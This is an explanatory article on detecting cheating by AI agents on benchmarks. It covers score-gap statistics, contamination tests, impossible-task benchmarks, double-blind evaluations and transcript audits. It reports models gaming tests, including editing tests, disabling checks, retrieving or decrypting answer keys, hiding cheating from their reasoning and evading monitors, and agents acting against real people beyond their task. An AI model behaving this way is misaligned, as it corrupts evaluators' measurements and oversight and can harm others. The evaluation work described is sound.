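Comparing scores cannot detect cheating as rare as Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of BrowseComp's answers, although anyone who read the transcripts for the two affected questions could see it. The two stolen answers among 1,266 questions raised the score by at most 0.16 points. The standard error of a single score of 87% is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,266), or about 0.95 points, which is six times as large. Comparing that score with one from a clean test of the same size raises the standard error to 1.3 points. For a gap of 0.16 points to reach two standard errors, each test would need over 360,000 questions.

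Running the same questions twice removes differences in difficulty, but agents don't give the same result every time. Only the questions whose result changes affect the gap, G. If the agent solves b of the n questions only in the first run and c only in the second, then G = (b − c)/n and SE(G) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If 65 BrowseComp questions change in one direction and 63 in the other, the gap is again 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.89. In this example about 10% of results change, which is not unusual, since Dreadnode found that 18.9% changed between prompts even on tasks where the model hadn't cheated. Averaging several runs of each question reduces this noise, but it is expensive on long web-research tasks.

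### New questions for an old test

The best-known comparison of this kind uses GSM1k, a private set of more than a thousand problems that people wrote to match GSM8k, a widely used public set of school maths problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation.

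GSM1k was easier to interpret than a test of agents would be. The models answered without web search, so looked-up answers could not explain a drop in score. School maths also changes so little that new problems need no new knowledge.

A private set loses its value as people use or publish it, so some benchmark makers keep adding questions. LiveBench adds new ones every month, and LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming competitions. An evaluator can then score a model only on questions newer than its training data. This deals with memorisation, but an agent with web access may still find a solution that somebody posted after the contest.

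Rewriting old questions takes less work. If a problem says that Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5, changing the numbers to 14 and 6 makes the memorised answer, 7, wrong. The change has to alter the answer, because rewording alone leaves the old one correct, and a model may already have trained on reworded versions, as Soofi S did with GPQA. New numbers can also make a problem harder, so a small drop in score after rewriting doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original.

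### LiveBrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the same idea to web research. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The question writers started from databases of news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out famous events that a model might have learned about in a late training update. Reviewers discarded a question if it could be answered from older sources alone.

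Without tools, every model tested got fewer than 2% of these questions right. On BrowseComp, the best model without tools found the right answer to 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. With web search, eleven models scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp but only 28% to 43% on LiveBrowseComp. The smallest drop was 13.8 points, for DeepSeek v3.2, and the largest was 35.8, for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 25 to 40 points, but two models lost less than 25 and none lost 40.)

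Chance can't explain drops of this size. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, and the standard error of that drop is at most 3 points, assuming a full run of BrowseComp.

Unequal difficulty is a more serious possibility, so the researchers had people attempt both tests using only web search. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. Many comparisons lack this useful check, but it doesn't prove that the two tests are equally hard for a model. For example, a model may depend more than a person does on how well its search tool covers recent pages.

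The researchers attribute the drop mainly to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", in which an agent guesses an answer from what it already knows and then searches for confirmation. In their transcripts, more than half of the search queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved. They stress that contamination is not the only explanation, since a model with broad knowledge can guess well without having seen the test. The drop therefore doesn't show how much cheating occurred. Most users would welcome an agent that knows where to look, but a high BrowseComp score may mislead users who need an agent to research recent events.

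*LiveBrowseComp* is also useful only for a limited time. Its questions are on Hugging Face, and models trained since its publication may know the facts that were new in spring 2026.

### What happens when a rerun removes too much

Rerunning a test with less access, as Cursor and Scale AI did, can also cut the agent off from legitimate sources. Another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* shows that fruitless searching can itself lower a score.

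The researchers used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and removed every document that supported a correct answer. Six models could still search the library, but only irrelevant or misleading material remained. Given four attempts at each question, the models found the right answer to 26.1% of questions on average without any tools, but only 6.2% with the depleted library. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models may have abandoned correct guesses after reading misleading documents, or withheld guesses they couldn't support.

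An evaluator who blocks a few copies of a benchmark removes much less than this. Even so, a model may lose points after a block because its searches become longer and more confusing, as well as because answers are missing. Evaluators also block different things, which makes their score gaps hard to compare. NIST recommends that each benchmark have standard expectations about what agents may use.

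Even a clear ten-point drop would not establish its cause. The model might have memorised the answers in training, come across them in an innocent search, or set out to find them. Testing under extra conditions can help narrow this down. If the score stays high when the model has no tools, it probably comes from memory or general knowledge. If the score falls only when the evaluator blocks copies of the benchmark, the model was probably retrieving answers. But under any set of conditions, evaluators cannot tell from scores alone whether the model came across those copies or went looking for them.

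### Statistical tests for memorised questions

A statistical test can sometimes detect memorisation without a second set of questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) proposes one based on the order of the questions. If a benchmark's file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. The tester compares the probability of the published order with those of random shuffles, much as one can compare a canary with other random strings.

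The test's false-alarm rate is known in advance, which is rare in this field. But it detects only models that trained on the questions in their published order. It would miss a model that trained on them one at a time from revision websites, or on a shuffled or reworded copy. If the file runs from easy questions to hard ones, a model that never trained on it might also assign that order a higher probability.

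Likelihood-based tests instead check whether a model assigns the benchmark's questions a suspiciously high probability compared with similar text it can't have seen. Such text is hard to find. Older questions may be more predictable because the training data contain more writing from their time, and stock phrases are predictable for every model. For text that appeared only once in a huge training set, these tests often do little better than guessing. Like the likelihood test for canaries, both kinds of test are often impossible on closed models.

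A positive result doesn't show how much the score rose. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another that found score inflation grew with the amount of leaked data and the size of the model. Neither kind of test can detect an answer that an agent looks up during a run, because the answer never enters the model's weights.

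### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Unequal difficulty doesn't matter if the honest score is known to be zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) achieves this by making the tests of existing coding tasks contradict the written specification. In the formula above, p₂ is then 0, so the gap equals the pass rate.

The researchers made two versions of each task. In the one-off version, they changed one test to expect a wrong value. For example, one function has to count certain integers between 10 and 20, and the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it. A language model wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that still passed with the original fix or with no fix. In the prompt, they instructed agents not to modify the tests,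 and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but 2.9% of the simpler problems from LiveCodeBench. Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models on similar tasks. Ghosh (2026) used the LiveCodeBench version in *Truthgate*, and Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 short Python tasks for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*.

| Study | Tasks | Share passed |
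|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one test altered | GPT-5 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48%, o3 39% |
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, one test altered | Claude Sonnet 5.5 43%, Claude Opus 5.5 6%, Claude Haiku 5.5 3% |
| Ozer and Nti | 20 short Python tasks | Gemini 3.6 Flash 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, Qwen3.7-Plus 69%, Kimi K3 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 0% |

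(Ozer and Nti also counted runs in which the agent edited the test file. Including the conflicting tasks, none of which any model passed, Ghosh's rates are 21.7%, 2.8% and 1.7%.)

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of one set of impossible tasks and none of another, so these rates describe a model in a particular set-up, not a fixed trait. Instructions also matter a great deal. Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. When they added that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is fine, no agent cheated in 280 runs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a human reduced its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

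Unclear instructions may excuse a model for fitting its code to a bad test, but they don't explain why it would keep quiet about doing so. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to make a repair that it openly discloses. Kimi K3 often did this, clearly explaining the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs. Gemini 3.6 Flash never did so in 120 runs, although it recognised the conflict in its reasoning every time.

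The rule that every pass is a shortcut has an exception. When the researchers hid the tests, passes fell to nearly zero. According to a footnote in *ImpossibleBench*, most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents writing code general enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Phan and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to measuring answer access than ImpossibleBench, which mainly measures grader gaming. Phan and colleagues give agents tasks that call for independent work, but leave answers, such as a photograph's coordinates or an existing code fix, where the agents can find them. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every run of the visual tasks but never looked for the existing fix in the coding tasks. The researchers warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

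### Keeping a private test private

A developer that promises not to train on private questions still receives them on its servers as readable text, and the evaluator can't check that it keeps the promise. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights, which few companies will do.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The main partner, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,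 frontier-class AI model* mentions a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but it used an old public model and public questions, so neither side had a secret to protect.

One side uploads the model and the other uploads the prompts to a secure enclave, a protected environment on a rented computer. The computer's processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the cloud company can't read. The hardware also signs a fingerprint of the running software, which both sides can check before they upload anything. Code runs only after both have approved it. The results then go to the evaluator, and the enclave shuts down.

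This protects the questions from accidental reuse in training far better than a promise does, but it offers weaker protection against a determined developer. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor restrict it to approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google's own services also signed and verified the proof of which software was running. The scheme assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude, and in this case the cloud provider also owned the model.

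The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot doesn't show whether Gemini does worse on questions Google has never seen. An enclave also can't undo earlier contamination. It is less suited to testing web-research agents, which have to send out search queries that may contain parts of the secret question. The pilot ran a small model on a single graphics chip, and larger models will need many linked enclaves. But according to Trask and colleagues, the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing cost.

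## Auditing transcripts

Evaluators can often tell from a run's transcript whether a model went looking for an answer, which they cannot tell by comparing scores. Reading transcripts by hand takes too long when a benchmark produces thousands of them. For one study of its hacking exercises, AISI collected 6,390 transcripts, most of them 100 to 800 messages long, from nine models that each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Evaluators therefore have language models read the transcripts first, and people check what the models flag.

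### How CAISI's tool works

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool the agency built to search its own evaluation records. For each benchmark, the evaluators write a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat, with examples of what counts and what does not. On Cybench, downloading a walkthrough of the challenge would count as cheating, but reading the documentation for a programming language would not. An "other" category covers anything the evaluators did not foresee.

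The tool combines the rubric with the transcript, including every tool call and its result, and with information about the task. This information includes the original scorer's verdict and the intended solution, such as the gold patch for a SWE-bench task or the write-up of a Cybench challenge. CAISI added the verdict because the reviewing models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had passed. It added the solution because the models often mistook honest work on hacking tasks for cheating, since task designers hide flags in so many ways.

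Three language models then review the material. For each suspected violation, a reviewer names the category, gives its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its judgement and lists the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark the case as an "unintended solution" if the cheating led directly to a pass, which separates attempts that affected the score from those that failed.

The tool averages the three confidence scores, and CAISI's published results include cases that average at least 5. If a model that flags nothing adds a zero, a case flagged by only one model averages at most 3.3. Averaging therefore filters out a single model's false alarms, but it can also discard real cases that only one model detected.

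Finally, people check the results. CAISI's staff used the message numbers to find the relevant passages and confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This step removes false alarms, but it can't catch cases that the reviewers missed.

CAISI developed the rubric over several rounds. It began with deliberately broad instructions, asking reviewers to flag any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged runs and narrowed the rules. When reviewers disagreed, the rule was often unclear. Starting too broadly makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a run that nobody flagged.

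### What CAISI found

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Cases | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading the fix in a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Writing code that passes the tests but doesn't fix the bug | o4-mini: 5 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Editing the tests | o4-mini: 8; four other models: 1 or 2 each | No |
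| Cybench | Guessing the flag from clues in the task | All 14 models | No |

Only the first two rows involve an answer key. The third row covers grader gaming. In one run from that row, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

Each model attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, so o3's two copied fixes come to 0.4% of its runs. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Some models guessed at the flag in most of their Cybench runs, but no guess was right. An evaluator who looks only at successful cheating will therefore miss most attempts.

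CAISI also discovered that agents had found the Cybench flag left in a configuration file. The scorer could not detect this because the flag was correct, but the transcript shows where the flag came from.

### What CAISI changed

The audit showed that CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. On security tasks, they had other good reasons to go online, such as reading documentation or looking up the factors of a large number in a public database. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency now runs coding evaluations entirely offline. In security evaluations, agents can install packages and visit sites on an approved list.

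It also rewrote its instructions. Its Cybench prompt had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. Its CVE-Bench prompt had been too strict, limiting models to the files provided and forbidding them to look up any more about the known flaw they had to exploit. Human security researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, so the new rule allows this and forbids only looking up further information about the flaw, such as detailed analyses. Another new rule fails any attempt that achieves the required effect without exploiting that flaw, because several models had done this and the automatic scorer had accepted it.

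The clearer rules in the new prompts also made the audit more accurate. Reviewers raised fewer false alarms, presumably because they no longer had to guess what the evaluator meant to allow.

CAISI recommends enforcing the rules as well as stating them. If violations are rare, people can find the affected runs afterwards and discard them. If violations are common, the scoring system can include a language model that marks such runs as failures. This is riskier because a false alarm turns an honest pass into a failure without human review.

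Publishing transcripts lets outsiders repeat an audit. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' posted transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access. SWE-bench's public records also let people measure the effect of the Git history loophole after it was discovered. Published transcripts can also leak solutions, so CAISI suggests releasing them for only a representative subset of tasks.

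### Searching for exact text

A simple program can do part of an audit without a language model's judgement. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns descriptions into small simulated environments, such as text games. One of its agents searches the web for missing details, so it could have come across the benchmarks' reference programs.

To check, they split all the text the agent had retrieved for each task at the spaces, did the same with the reference program, and looked for any sequence of ten consecutive pieces that occurred in both. They found none in 151 tasks. This result is less surprising because they had also blocked the benchmarks' dataset pages and some of the original source code.

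Ten matching pieces in a row are strong evidence that a page contained part of the solution, because two programmers rarely write the same long sequence independently. But the test counts `a+b` as one piece and `a + b` as three, so it may miss a copy with different spacing. It would also miss a page that explained the solution in ordinary prose, and it cannot detect answers shorter than ten pieces, which include most dates, names and flags. Hu and colleagues conclude only that "egregious" leakage is unlikely, which is a fair reading of their result.

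When answers are short, an auditor can instead search the retrieved text for the question and have a language model judge whether the answer is there too, as *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* did for medical exams. Either way, a match shows that the agent retrieved the material, but not that it used it.

### Searching for keywords

Keyword searches take even fewer resources, and they work well when the wording hardly varies. In its study of 6,390 transcripts, AISI searched for "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and found it in 30% of one model's transcripts. Because that model had often refused to try, its low score was poor evidence of what it could do.

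Keyword searches can miss cases when the wording varies. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched Cybench transcripts for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but people reading the transcripts found others that contained none of these words.

Cheating is probably harder to find in what the agent writes, since an agent can open a file of answers without mentioning it. It makes more sense to search the tool calls and their results for strings such as the address of a dataset host or the identifier of the code change that fixed the bug. Searching for the answer itself can also help. In a hacking exercise, the flag appears in honest runs too, but the auditor can find the first tool result that contains it, and the command just before that usually shows how the agent got it.

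### Searching across many runs

Reviewers that read one transcript at a time can miss patterns that are obvious only across runs. The Meerkat audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues was designed to find these patterns. It groups similar transcripts, and an agent investigates the groups, reading further wherever it finds something suspicious.

On Terminal-Bench, Meerkat found a submission whose harness gave the agents the answers in 415 of 429 runs (97%). A rate that high across unrelated tasks suggests a cause that all the runs share. A reviewer who read only one of these transcripts might see nothing wrong, because the agent was set up to use the material its harness provided.

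An audit also has to trace where an answer came from. Counting these 415 runs as self-initiated answer access would have blamed the model for something the harness's developers did.

### Checking the reviewers

A language model that reviews transcripts can be wrong, so evaluators have to test it. Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, CAISI and METR, recommend comparing the reviewing model's verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts. The sample should include passes, failures, borderline cases and every category in the rubric. Above all, it should include runs that the reviewing model did not flag, because only those runs can show what it missed.

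In the medical study, people checked only the leaks that the detector had flagged on one benchmark, MedQA, and found that 94.85% were real. That figure doesn't measure how many leaks the detector missed. The detector's 83% success rate comes from Medbullets, where people's labels also covered missed cases, and probably means it caught ten leaks out of twelve. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

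Several of the guide's other recommendations address weaknesses of the language models that review transcripts. These reviewers sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it doesn't, so they should have to cite the passage. They also tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts. Dreadnode had this problem with transcripts of more than 100 messages, and most of AISI's were longer than that. Splitting a transcript into parts helps, but a reviewer that sees only the end of a run may not know that the agent read the answer 200 messages earlier.

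The guide also suggests looking first at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at models that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. This works well for finding cheating but not for measuring how common it is, because the selected runs are not typical.

In the guide's example, the reviewing model, which the text names as both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 99.0% of 400 runs correctly. It was looking for refusals, which are usually easier to recognise than cheating, so an evaluator can't assume the same accuracy for other behaviours. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the whole test whenever the model changes.

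### What a flag rate implies

Suppose that a reviewer flags 90% of the runs in which the agent cheated (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 97% of those in which it didn't (its specificity). If r is the true rate of cheating, the share of runs it flags is

f = 0.90r + 0.03(1 − r)

The first part consists of correct flags and the second of false alarms. Solving for r gives

r = (f − 0.03) / 0.87

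If the reviewer flags 12% of the runs, the true rate is about 10.3%. In 1,000 runs, that would look like this:

| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 93 | 27 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

About three quarters of the flags are correct. The same reviewer's flags are much less reliable when cheating is rare. If 1% of the 1,000 agents cheated, the reviewer would catch nine of the ten cheaters but also flag about 30 honest agents, so only about 23% of its flags would be correct. An evaluator who published the raw flag rate, 3.9%, would report almost four times the true rate of cheating.

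The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity, which evaluators rarely know precisely. With a flag rate of 12%, the true rate would be 8.2% if the specificity were 95% instead of 97%, and 12.4% if it were 99%. Distinguishing between these specificities takes a lot of labelling, since even 300 honest runs checked by hand leave a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Using several reviewers can help considerably. If three such reviewers made mistakes independently and a flag required two to agree, the false alarm rate would fall from 3% to about 0.3% and sensitivity would rise to 97%. If 1% of transcripts involved gaming, about 79% of flags would be right. In practice the benefit is smaller, because reviewers that read the same transcript with the same rubric will sometimes make the same mistake.

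Having people read every flagged run removes the false alarms but leaves the ten missed cases among the 880 unflagged runs. If they also read 100 of those 880, chosen at random, they have about a 30% chance of finding none of the ten.

AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many cases it misses. People probably find the obvious cases first, so the monitor may miss a larger share of the cases they haven't found. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but it can't guarantee this.

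### When an audit finds nothing

An audit with no hits doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If each run has a chance p of containing cheating, the chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, which is approximately

p = 3/n

The upper limit on the true rate is about 2% for the 151 tasks that Hu and colleagues checked. CAISI found no copied fixes by GPT-5 in 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but the model's true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

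These limits assume that the reviewer catches every case. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). For example, if the reviewer catches 83% of cases and finds none in 151 runs, the upper limit is 2.4%. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and typical of those the evaluator wants to know about, so a clean audit of easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones.

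### Asking the model or reading its reasoning

Asking a model whether it cheated would take less work than auditing its transcripts, but the answer may be unreliable, because the models that AISI asked described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called such an action acceptable in one case and unacceptable in another.

A confession is still useful because it shows the auditor where to look, but a denial is much less useful. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs, admits to half of those cases, and never confesses to something it didn't do. After a denial, the chance that it cheated is still 5.3%, roughly half of what it was before the auditor asked.

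A monitor that searched only the models' written reasoning would also miss many cases, since the cheating often doesn't appear there. AISI could not check this for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning, a limitation many outside evaluators share. Tool calls are better evidence because every file an agent opens or page it downloads through the harness leaves an entry in the record.

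Some of these methods may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at keeping something out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models also evaded monitoring more often than earlier ones in simulated tests where the monitor saw only their actions. The models were told to do these things, so the tests measure what they can do rather than how often they do it unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

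An auditor who measured a reviewer's sensitivity on last year's models therefore shouldn't assume it still holds. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% while the true cheating rate stays at 10.3%, the flag rate drops from 12% to 8.9%. The newer model would seem to cheat less even though it cheats just as often, because its cheating is harder to detect.

An audit after the run also comes too late to prevent harm. In one of AISI's security tests, agents with internet access went outside their task and took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since added monitoring during its evaluations and tighter controls on internet access. Live monitoring can also protect the measurement, because the evaluator can stop an agent before it reaches the answers.

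### What a transcript can establish

A complete transcript shows what information reached the agent and when. If an agent writes a working patch at step 40 and opens the official fix at step 60, the patch can't have come from that fix. If the agent opens the fix first and then writes a patch that matches it line by line, it most likely copied the fix. The harness has to store the transcript where the agent can't alter it.

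The motive is harder to establish, because a model can run the same command to debug honestly or to search for the fix, and it may not have written down all of its reasoning.

A transcript also can't show whether the agent would have solved the task without the answer. To find out, an evaluator has to block the agent's access to the answer and rerun the task, as Cursor did with SWE-bench Pro.
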